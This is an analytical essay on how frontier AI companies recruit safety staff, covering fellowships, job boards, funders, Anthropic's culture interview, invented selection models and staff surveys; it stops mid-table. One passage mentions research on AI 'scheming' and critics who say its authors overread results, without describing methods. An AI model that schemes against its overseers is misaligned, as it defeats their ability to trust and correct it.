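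The table compares two company fellowships with two nonprofit ones. The terms come from MATS, the listing *Astra Fellowship*, Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* and Particle.news's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*.

| Programme | Run by | Length | Pay | Computing or research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | Nonprofit | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work |
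| Astra | Constellation, a nonprofit research centre | 5 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Almost 5 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |

The companies pay about twice as much as Astra. At Anthropic, the fellowship also works as a long job trial. The company's staff select the fellows, offer the projects and judge the results, so for about a third of fellows, Anthropic has done much of the nominating and screening before formal hiring begins. A MATS fellow with an Anthropic mentor is in a similar position, but has other mentors nearby and can more easily take the same paper and reference to another employer.

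### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

Many people in the field look for work on the 80,000 Hours job board. In November 2026 it listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all in safety, policy or security, along with jobs at nonprofits and in government. That July, the board had stopped posting senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because its manager thought work on AI had become much more urgent. About 88% of users already clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026).

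In 2024, after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, critics asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Most of them belonged to effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours grew out of, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. They argued that OpenAI had been reckless and manipulative and did not deserve free recruiting help. They also thought readers would take a listing as an endorsement despite the disclaimer, and that OpenAI could call work "alignment" when it mainly improved its products. One critic doubted that the listings achieved anything, since anyone capable of important safety work at OpenAI would already have heard of the company. Some wanted Anthropic removed as well.

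The board's manager replied that it lists jobs in which a person could do good and does not endorse the employers. The manager argued that security jobs were worth filling even at a reckless company, because it would be bad for the world if its models leaked. 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and it later reworded the disclaimer. The manager would consider dropping a team's listings if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year.

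The critics were probably right that casual readers see a listing as approval. One critic's suggestion, a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours endorsed, would have solved much of the problem. It is less clear that removing OpenAI from the job board would make its safety staff more willing to object. OpenAI can fill its posts without the job board, and it would mainly lose applicants who had read 80,000 Hours' warnings about it and are therefore more likely than most to arrive with doubts.

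### Who pays for the training

The donors MATS thanked for 2024 included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Foresight Institute. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $205 million for work on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, a publication it funds. Transformer describes the donors behind MATS and ARENA as a tight circle with links to effective altruism.

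Some of these donors have a stake in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested in the same round. There are personal ties as well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

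Donors mostly influence which programmes exist and how large they get, and none of this evidence shows that they choose the fellows or tell them what to think. Donors who have invested in a frontier company presumably believe at least one such company should exist. Even so, they have paid for a programme whose graduates also join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

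### Shared assumptions and the charge of insularity

By the time recruits apply for jobs, they have read many of the same arguments and often know the same people. The job board's manager wrote in a comment that applicants with great credentials often don't fit because the jobs require "high context" in effective altruism or AI safety (*All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*). Most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a frontier company, according to Transformer. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew.

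These ties could make dissent riskier. A MATS graduate who publicly condemns Anthropic may be condemning a former mentor whose reference they may need for their next job.

The arguments that newcomers absorb are not especially flattering to the companies. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that somebody has to build AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, because the market forces behind it are too strong. Kidd also called the race between the companies "very reckless" and wanted governments to slow it down. This is the outlook of a frightened accepter. People who go through these programmes probably fear AI more than the average engineer does, since the programmes recruit and teach them on the premise that it could be catastrophic. Some may just want the job. Kidd guessed that a junior engineer joining a frontier company could expect about $350,000 a year, and no less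 for working on safety.

MATS also admits people company recruiters might pass over. About a fifth of its fellows have no bachelor's degree, and the oldest fellow in one recent group was in their late fifties or so. MATS has invited applications from people with backgrounds in national security, biosecurity and nuclear policy.

Academics outside the community are more critical. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers who study language processing complain that trainees in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, ignore mainstream research and rediscover known methods. Another group compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, which confirmation bias distorted. Most papers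 on scheming come from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon, and the group worried that these authors would read too much into their results. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, found that one of safety researchers' three usual reasons for not publishing in academic venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

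The usual explanation for why the AI safety community trains its own recruits is that universities are too slow and too poor. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in this field. Peer review in computer science is also in bad shape, and some reviewers hand the work to ChatGPT. Most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe concern until quite recently, so the community had to train its own people. These reasons explain well how the field became separate, but they do little to justify its shared assumptions, which outsiders still rarely get to test.

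If the complaint about scheming research is correct, people from this community see danger in test results too readily, and a company that hires them should hear more warnings than it would from other staff. They are more likely to overlook the question of whether the company should be building the model at all, because the people who trained them, and may employ them, have mostly settled it already.

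### From companies to governments and nonprofits

Safety researchers also leave the companies for government and nonprofit jobs. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Jacob Hilton left OpenAI and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, according to Transformer.

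One argument for taking such a post is that these employers need the help more than frontier companies do. The companies are famous and pay extremely well, so they can usually find another good researcher, while a government institute that loses one may have to drop a line of testing. A government tester, like OpenAI's outside assessors, also does not answer to the company's managers. The pay is usually lower, though the gap varies by employer. Kidd put research scientists' salaries at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, and thought METR offered more than $300,000 for most of its jobs.

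Because so many people move in both directions, the outside bodies employ many of the same kind of people as the companies. Apollo Research, one of the four organizations now assessing OpenAI's models from inside, has MATS alumni among its founders, and Hobbhahn was among the advisers who helped MATS choose its mentors. Christiano left OpenAI years before he returned to oversee it. Such people may well object more freely when the company doesn't pay their salary. But if a company asked them to nominate its next head of safety, they would probably suggest someone from the same circle.

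## Why most applicants already accept frontier development

A researcher who finishes one of these training programmes can often choose between a frontier company and a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. People who think the company should not be building frontier AI mostly choose one of the others, so the company never interviews them. The companies don't seem to publish how many of their applicants object to frontier development, but the arguments that researchers weigh before applying suggest that the number is small and that the objectors who do apply have unusual reasons.

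### The advice never to join

The strictest advice is to refuse any job, including safety jobs, at a company trying to build superhuman AI. On this view, the companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and none of them has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. Safety researchers also help make AI more capable, since alignment work can speed up development. Even a test for dangerous abilities can become a target for colleagues who want a more capable model.

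People who give this advice also doubt that insiders will be able to raise the alarm. Companies share their most sensitive results only with senior staff, so a newcomer may never see them. A whistleblower probably gets only one chance before the company reassigns them, which tempts people to wait for better evidence until it is too late. These doubts are reasonable, but an outsider doesn't get even one chance, and today's newcomers may be senior in three years, if there is that much time left.

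80,000 Hours calls the question of whether to work at a frontier AI company "complicated". It advises against most jobs there, such as those in sales, communications or making models more capable, unless the applicant trusts the leadership a great deal. It thinks some jobs in safety, policy and security are among the best available for reducing risk. Its guide draws on three surveys of people the organization considers experts, but does not report how many took each side.

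One of those advisers argued that even work on capabilities does little harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field, while the experience could make that person much more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical work. The calculation also understates the harm, since a frontier company employs far fewer researchers than the whole field and presumably hires the ones it expects to matter most. The guide makes a similar point against the claim that somebody else would do the job anyway, because a job offer is evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate and so would do more damage if the work is harmful.

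According to the guide, frontier companies suit people who question the impact of their work, resist social pressure and can afford to quit. This nearly describes a willing dissenter. The guide also advises recruits to watch for changes to their job, because companies have reportedly suggested other roles to people who applied to work on catastrophic risks.

### The case for joining

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives an unusually frank account of why someone frightened of AI would take a job at a company building it. Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of AI, then joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and does not think Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for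 building superintelligence safely.

Carlsmith joined anyway mainly because he thinks a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can show the industry how to test for danger, publish credible evidence when it finds some, and support regulation. He thinks this probably outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He also thinks a person can do good inside an institution that does harm overall, so he might have taken the job even if he had judged Anthropic harmful.

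He agrees with the companies' opponents that somebody needs to restrain AI development, perhaps by halting it. But a pause would mostly give people time, and he wants them to use it to learn how to make AI safe. Anthropic (2026) gives a related reason for its own position, that effective safety research needs close contact with frontier systems. 80,000 Hours also mentions the stronger models, greater computing power and better-informed colleagues that researchers have inside the companies.

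Holden Karnofsky, who made the same move before Carlsmith, has described in an interview when he personally would stop. A commenter quoted it in reply to Carlsmith. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, Karnofsky would want no part in building it. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since governments and rivals might take the warning seriously or might laugh at it and carry on. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in the company. This is a reason to want the same argument from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

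Carlsmith only just counts as someone who accepts frontier development. He thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in it, but also that Anthropic may eventually reach a point where it should drop out of the race on its own. Before starting, he negotiated the right to publish his views on AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. He also accepted shares, after some hesitation and with a promise to reconsider. One commenter objected that a person who may have to call a model unsafe should not lose a fortune by doing so. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected their own judgment, and that friends, status and not wanting to hurt anyone's feelings influenced it much more. If the employee is right, taking away the shares would leave most of the bias.

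### Would a less careful rival lead instead?

Most accepters rely on some version of the claim that if a careful company stopped, a careless one would build the same thing. This is plausible, but the careful company also makes the race more crowded, so the claim needs some arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the careful company is the first to build a really dangerous system, *c* the risk of catastrophe if it is, and *r* the risk if a rival gets there first in a world where the careful company does not exist. Let *r′* be the rival's risk when it also has to compete with the careful company. The careful company makes the world safer only if

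p × c + (1 − p) × r′ < r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful company has a 30% chance of developing advanced AI first, at a risk of 10%, while its rivals' risk is 20%. If competing with them doesn't change their risk, the total risk falls from 20% to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. But if rivals hurry and their risk rises above about 24%, the world would have been safer without the careful company. If the company's chance of being first is only 10%, a rise to a little over 21% would cancel the benefit.

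Some evidence suggests that careful companies make their rivals more careful. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar policies within about a year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" on safety. The companies have also differed in how well they handle safety. In 2024 a scorecard called AI Lab Watch rated Anthropic best at avoiding extreme risks, with Meta and Microsoft far behind.

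On the other hand, 80,000 Hours points out that all the companies face the same commercial pressure, which makes them behave more alike. Anthropic's retreat from its original commitment to pause fits that worry. A commenter in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argued that Anthropic makes OpenAI and others hastier, though not by much. The commenter reasoned that even a company that cares nothing about extinction will sometimes delay a product to fix bugs or security holes, but is less willing to wait when another company might launch first.

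Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could be right even if Anthropic's case is sound. Suppose that the careful company's chance of being first rises to 70% and the other numbers stay the same. It would then contribute 7 percentage points of risk, against 6 for all its rivals together, making it the company most likely to cause the catastrophe. The total risk would still be 13%, compared with 20% in a world without it. But the researchers Adler knows may also think that Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals, and if that is true, the argument fails.

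Another argument for moving quickly is that delay could make later progress more sudden. Chips keep accumulating, so a company that started later could scale up much faster, leaving society less time to adapt. OpenAI has made a similar argument, though 80,000 Hours notes that it is hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's efforts to build far more computing power.

The argument about rivals is coherent and could well be correct for one company at a time, but it can't justify frontier development at every company, since they can't all be more careful than the rest. It is also easy to abuse. Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nobody can measure how much faster other companies have moved as a result, so applicants have to guess. People who guess that the effect is small tend to apply, and the rest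 tend to stay away.

### Why staff come to think alike

Organizational psychologists and economists have studied this kind of sorting for decades. Benjamin Schneider's *The People Make the Place* (1987) gave the best-known account, the attraction-selection-attrition model. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations choose applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. Each step makes the staff more alike, even if nobody intends it. Schneider warned that an organization can become so uniform that it fails to notice changes around it.

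An employer has good reasons to want applicants who already accept its mission. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled workers who care about their organization's purpose. Those who share their employer's mission work hard without large bonuses. This matters most in jobs where results are hard to measure, such as safety testing, where a company can't easily tell a thorough tester who found nothing from a lazy one. But in the model, well-matched staff can also make an organization conservative and slow to change course. A tester who believes in building AI safely may work very hard on safety without ever questioning whether to build it.

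Canice Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) argues that an employer who can't reward good work directly should often hire people with a bias, such as social workers who care more about their clients than the taxpayer does, or police officers who are harder on suspects. By the same logic, a company that really wanted to find dangers might hire testers who were too ready to see them. But Prendergast also found that applicants tend to come from both extremes, those whose bias the employer most wants and those whose bias it least wants, because both care a lot about the decisions that come with the job. Some objectors should therefore want a safety post more than a researcher with mild views does, because they hope to slow the company down.

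Eric Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010) explains why colleagues would agree even without loyalty to a mission. People like to work with those who share their beliefs because they expect such colleagues to make the right decisions. A manager who thinks speed is essential will trust a deputy who thinks so too. Once hired, people also learn from the same experiences, so their beliefs become more alike. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei adds to that shared experience with essays, long internal memos and a talk to all staff twice a month, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

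80,000 Hours warns job-seekers that employees will be keen to describe the good their company does. Most will be honest about it, but they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions".

### An invented example with 1,000 researchers

None of these theories gives the size of the effect. An invented example shows how large it could be even when each step seems mild. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for safety work at a frontier company, 400 of them objectors and the rest accepters. 10% of the objectors apply, compared with 40% of the accepters. Of those who apply, 5% of the objectors and 10% of the accepters pass the interviews, perhaps because interviewers ask about the company's mission. After a few years, 50% of the objectors who were hired and 80% of the accepters are still there.

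| Stage | Objectors | Accepters | Objectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Applied | 40 | 240 | 14% |
| Hired | 2 | 24 | 8% |
| Still there | 1 | about 19 | 5% |

Two in five people in the field the company hires from think it should not be developing frontier AI, but only one in twenty of its staff think so. This difference could arise without anyone rejecting candidates for their objections. Interviewers may have turned some objectors down for seeming unenthusiastic, and some of the staff who left may just have been unhappy.

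A quicker way to get the same answer is to use odds, meaning the number of objectors divided by the number of accepters. The odds start at 400/600, or 0.667. Each stage multiplies them by the objectors' rate divided by the accepters' rate, which is 10/40 = 0.25 for applying, 5/10 = 0.5 for the interviews and 50/80 = 0.625 for staying:

0.667 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.052.

Odds of 0.052 mean about 52 objectors for every 1,000 accepters, so objectors make up 0.052/1.052, or about 5%, of the two groups combined. If objectors stayed as long as accepters, the last factor would be 1 and their share would be about 8%.

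A team of ten drawn at random from these staff has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one objector, compared with over 99% for a team drawn at random from the original 1,000. The chance that a team drawn from the staff has two or more objectors is only about 9%, so an objector will usually be the only one on their team. Objectors are probably spread less evenly across real teams, since managers recruit people they know and objectors may gather around a sympathetic manager.

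People's views change, though the example treats them as fixed. Some objectors change their minds after joining, which lowers their share further. People who accept frontier development can also come to object to it, as Jacob Coxon apparently did before resigning from Anthropic. If people who come to object usually leave, the company loses these objectors about as quickly as it produces them.

### The boycott problem

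People who believe a company is endangering the world have an obvious reason not to work there, but each objector who stays away makes the staff more uniform and less likely to question the whole project. In the invented example, suppose 40 objectors would have applied, but a campaign persuades half of them not to. The company then hires one objector instead of two, and the objectors' eventual share of staff falls from 5% to 2.5%. A team of ten would have a 23% chance of including an objector, down from 40%. The company loses one of its 26 recruits, whom it could replace from the next round of applicants.

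A boycott would hurt a company much more if applicants who accept frontier development joined it, but they have no reason to. Objectors can hurt the company more by refusing to work there if they have rare skills, or if they refuse publicly and discourage others from joining. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026, and that Coxon spoke to them. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by then. It was founded largely by and for people from the safety community, and some prominent members of that community now call it a threat. If their students and colleagues listen to them, Anthropic will keep growing but with fewer recruits who share their doubts.

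This doesn't mean objectors have a duty to apply. An objector who joins and says nothing contributes work to a project they think is wrong and changes none of its decisions. Their name may also reassure the public, a danger Carlsmith acknowledges in his own case. And if disappointed believers dissent more often than objectors do, the boycott does little to reduce dissent. Objectors who stay away can also test models for a government or a nonprofit.

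Carlsmith also takes seriously the opposite complaint, that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry most about AI. Concentrating them in one company encourages group-think, makes them reluctant to criticise it in public and leaves fewer of them to work elsewhere. He accepted that he was making the problem worse. The balance is different for an objector, who would make a frontier company's staff less uniform but leave the outside bodies that check it with one fewer critic. Which effect matters more depends on whether the objector would have any influence inside the company, and a lone objector in a team of ten may have very little.

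### What surveys show about staff beliefs

The largest published survey of staff at a frontier company is probably Anthropic's own, from August 2026. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic employees and American adults many of the same questions. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, as did 5% of American workers.

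The two groups differed less in how they reasoned. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But among those who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it had cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, against 26% of the public. So the gap may come partly from what employees see every day and partly from the kind of person who goes to work at Anthropic. A single survey can't separate these two causes, but asking people the same questions when they are hired and again two years later would help.

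*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) compares 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 American adults. Those employees are only about a quarter of Anthropic's current staff, and the published comparison does not report safety staff separately.

More importantly, the survey measured what people expect of AI, not whether they think building it is justified. Two employees who both expect Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 may disagree about what to do, with one thinking that Anthropic must stay in front because the technology is coming anyway and the other concluding that everyone should stop. The 91% therefore shows that Anthropic's staff are unusual, but not how many of them accept frontier development.

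Interviews give a better idea of how the sorting happens. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, seven of them at frontier companies. Most of those seven saw a clear path to AI that could do AI research, while academics were more likely to expect serious obstacles. Participants from the companies said that "deep believers" tended to leave academia for frontier companies. They also said that company leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to discuss them. In universities, someone who talked about runaway AI progress risked being seen as a crackpot.

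Universities evidently also select for sceptics to some extent. Frontier companies attract people who think that AI will soon be extremely powerful, but many objectors think so too, so this belief does not by itself drive objectors away. The interviews are only suggestive, however. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. The four interviewees who had left frontier companies had mixed views about the path ahead, but four people are too few to show that doubters leave.

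There is also direct evidence that the companies' staff are not unanimous. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Some of them may not object to their employer's frontier development, since a person can want a ban that binds everyone and still think their employer should continue until it arrives. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban, but when a commenter asked him about the statement, he had not signed it because he was unsure how much public support it should require.

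No published survey seems to have asked safety staff whether their own company should be doing frontier development at its present pace, given what its rivals are doing. Such a survey would be cheap, but an outside body would have to run it and keep the answers anonymous, because few employees would want their manager to know they had answered no. If the same body also surveyed people who had left and people who had considered applying but decided against it, the results could replace the invented rates in the example.

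## How companies screen candidates for belief in their mission

In the invented example, objectors who applied were half as likely as accepters to pass the interviews. How realistic that is depends on what interviewers ask and which answers they like. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which interviews every candidate about their values.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic gives candidates a "culture interview" as well as technical ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*. The interviewer is an employee nominated for the task, who works from suggested questions rather than a full script. Candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder version,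 about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue.

In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), Anthropic's president said that the company had held the interview "since day one". But two former employees told Axios that it did not always include the question about the stock. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their workplaces, suggest that interviewers were asking that question by 2025. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to the share prospectus cited in Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026). At least four-fifths of the staff have therefore joined since the end of 2024, and many of them may have had to answer the stock question.

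Most companies use this kind of interview to check that a candidate has basic social skills, but Anthropic gives it more weight and asks more about ethics, according to people who described their own interviews to The Information, a technology news site. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through it "unscathed". That is the closest thing to a public failure rate, but it is only a rough guide, since a candidate could do badly on one question and still get an offer. Exponent, a company that coaches candidates, reports that recruiters warn people they can pass the technical rounds and still fail on culture.

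The engineer told The Information that Anthropic's recruiters also contact many candidates' former colleagues and friends to ask about their character. Former employees said that even back-office and policy recruits had a culture interview, according to the Washington Post investigation quoted by Slashdot. A hiring manager, presumably half joking, texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

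### What the question about the stock can show

Someone who would be miserable if a safety decision wiped out their shares has a strong motive not to recommend such a decision. A company that could identify and reject these people in interviews would probably end up with safety staff more willing to object.

Candidates can guess the right answer. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and candidates lose nothing by saying that money doesn't matter before they receive any shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of applicants really would put safety before their shares, and that 90% of these sincere applicants pass. If 30% of the others pass, the sincere make up 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or 56%, of those who pass. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 60%, that figure falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. This is still higher than the 30% among all applicants, so the question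 helps, but much less than it would without coaching.

Screening for belief in the mission may also penalise candour. One candidate wrote on Blind that, when asked whether they would be happy if the stock went to zero, they said no, because they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is a single anonymous post, and the writer may have misread the interviewer or failed for other reasons. But the candidate told a prospective employer something it didn't want to hear, at some risk to a very well-paid job, and safety staff should be able to do roughly the same.

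Even honest answers may not show whether a candidate would dissent. In the imagined case, Anthropic's leaders have already decided to stop, and the employee only has to accept the loss. Dissent usually arises in the opposite case, when leaders want to release a model, the stock is at a record high and a tester thinks the model is unsafe. Someone could be willing to lose their shares if the chief executive ordered a stop, and still be unable to tell the chief executive that a release is a mistake.

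The moral quandary comes closer to testing this, because it asks what the candidate did. Suppose two engineers each discovered that their employer, a carmaker, had falsified a brake test. One persuaded a manager to repeat the test. The other couldn't persuade the manager, went to the regulator and lost the job. Both could give a good answer in the interview, but the second has shown more willingness to dissent when it could hurt them personally. When Anthropic's recruiters call the carmaker, however, they may hear that the second engineer was difficult to work with.

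Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors in November 2026 that the company was "very paranoid" about safety and had a "no jerks" culture, according to AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026). Gazete Oksijen reports from the same event that he prefers people with small egos who work well in a team and care about the public good, and that he rejects even brilliant candidates who don't fit. A person with a small ego may find it easier to admit that their own project should stop. But dissenters often look like bad team players to the people they disagree with, and an interviewer could easily confuse the two in an hour.

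An interviewer could learn more by asking candidates to defend an unusual belief and then pushing back hard, to see whether they give way to someone who controls the hiring decision. However, candidates who suspect a test might argue more bravely than they would at work.

### Would an objector pass?

An objector could easily answer the question about the stock, since they would be relieved if Anthropic stopped building models. They would find it harder to explain why they want the job. An honest objector might answer, "I think you should stop building these models, and I want to be in the room to say so." None of the published accounts of the interview mentions a direct question about whether Anthropic should exist or describes a candidate who gave an answer like that.

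Anthropic's written values could support either welcoming dissent or resisting it. Its careers page, *Join the team*, asks staff to put the mission first and calls it "the final arbiter in our decisions". It adds that no one is a bystander and that each employee takes personal ownership of the mission. A tester who thinks a release is reckless can quote this to a manager who cares more about revenue. The same passage credits the mission with letting staff act quickly together, without competing goals pulling them in different directions. Someone who questions whether the company should be building frontier AI is introducing such a goal.

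*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An employee can therefore argue for stopping without rejecting the company's official reasoning, but only on the grounds that safe AI is impossible. An employee who thinks that safe AI is possible but that Anthropic is going too fast has to disagree with the chief executive's view of the race.

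Daniela Amodei's advice to other founders would help objectors if interviewers followed it. She warns against hiring people because they seem "sort of like me" and recommends writing down the qualities a company wants, with examples, and assessing candidates against them as objectively as possible. Bain Capital Ventures says Anthropic wants its team to have a shared understanding while allowing for disagreement. But the assessors are employees, and the Washington Post found that people inside Anthropic treat some contested beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans. An interviewer who believes this may think a candidate who wants to stop developing AI is naive about the world, which is a respectable reason to reject someone.

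Anthropic hires people with serious doubts, such as Joe Carlsmith. But Carlsmith was accepting, though frightened, and already well known, so his case doesn't show how a less famous applicant who thought Anthropic should never have been founded would fare.

The interview may favour people who would act on a judgment that a model is unsafe, because interviewers look for candidates who put ethics before money. But it may also screen out some of the people most likely to judge the whole project unsafe. Losing even a few of them could matter, since few objectors apply in the first place.

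### Amodei's doubts about new recruits

Amodei estimates that he spends 40–50% of his time on talent and culture, but he doesn't seem satisfied with the results. A source told Axios that he had expressed concern about people joining for the money (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). According to The Next Web, the engineer Gergely Orosz found this a strange complaint from a company that reportedly pays more than any other AI lab.

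Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one grade of software engineer. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. Early employees raise that average a lot, since an estimated 598 people besides the founders held more than $100 million each. Recent recruits typically have far less, but still enough to make them think carefully before resigning.

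Anthropic tries to limit the role of money in hiring by making each candidate a fixed offer and not negotiating. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that many of his staff were turning down offers from Meta and that he would not match them. Their refusals are some evidence of commitment, but an employee who cared only about money might also have stayed, because those who stayed kept their shares. Anthropic was worth about $170 billion around then and $1.35 trillion after the share sale, nearly eight times as much, though each share gained somewhat less because the company issued new ones.

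Amodei also uses recruits' reasons for joining to put pressure on competitors. When someone accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He claims that after about five such messages a rival gets sick of hearing it and soon has a team doing the same thing. We have only his word for how well this works, but his account suggests that many recruits arrive with a specific practice in mind. If Anthropic later drops that practice, those recruits will know exactly what they have lost and will have more reason to be disappointed than people who joined for the shares. This fits the hypothesis that disappointed believers are the most likely to dissent.

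### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

There is no comparably detailed public account of how OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta screens candidates for their beliefs. Google DeepMind's safety team said in a job advertisement that it wanted no single "type" of person, but the advertisement doesn't show whom the team hired. Interviewers at all three companies may well ask about safety or the company's goals, but without reports from candidates, it isn't possible to say whether they would reject someone for a wrong answer.

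More is public about how these companies use money and contracts to recruit and keep people. Axios reported that Meta spent heavily to bring leading researchers to its superintelligence group, and that several soon left, some for OpenAI. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI offered staff more than $2 million in bonuses, and $20 million or more in extra shares, not to join a rival start-up. It also reports that Google DeepMind made some researchers wait 6 to 12 months on full pay before they could join a competitor. A large retention bonus keeps both staff who accept the company's mission and staff who object to it, but it gives both a reason to avoid a quarrel.

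One company's screening can also affect who works at another. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic, had presumably passed Anthropic's culture interview before going through whatever screening OpenAI used.

### Why people stay

The investment firm SignalFire compared how well the companies kept employees hired over the previous two years, and Nolan reported the results in June 2025. Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires, slightly more than Google DeepMind and much more than OpenAI and Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and for DeepMind, the figure was almost eleven times.

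Newer figures instead measure how many people a company hires for each one it loses. Later in 2025, OODA Loop reported SignalFire's ratios for engineers. Fortune (2026) published ratios from Zeki, a data company, for research and advanced engineering staff.

| Company | Recent hires still there, SignalFire, mid-2025 | Engineers hired per engineer lost, SignalFire, later in 2025 | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per one lost, Zeki |
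|---|---|---|---|
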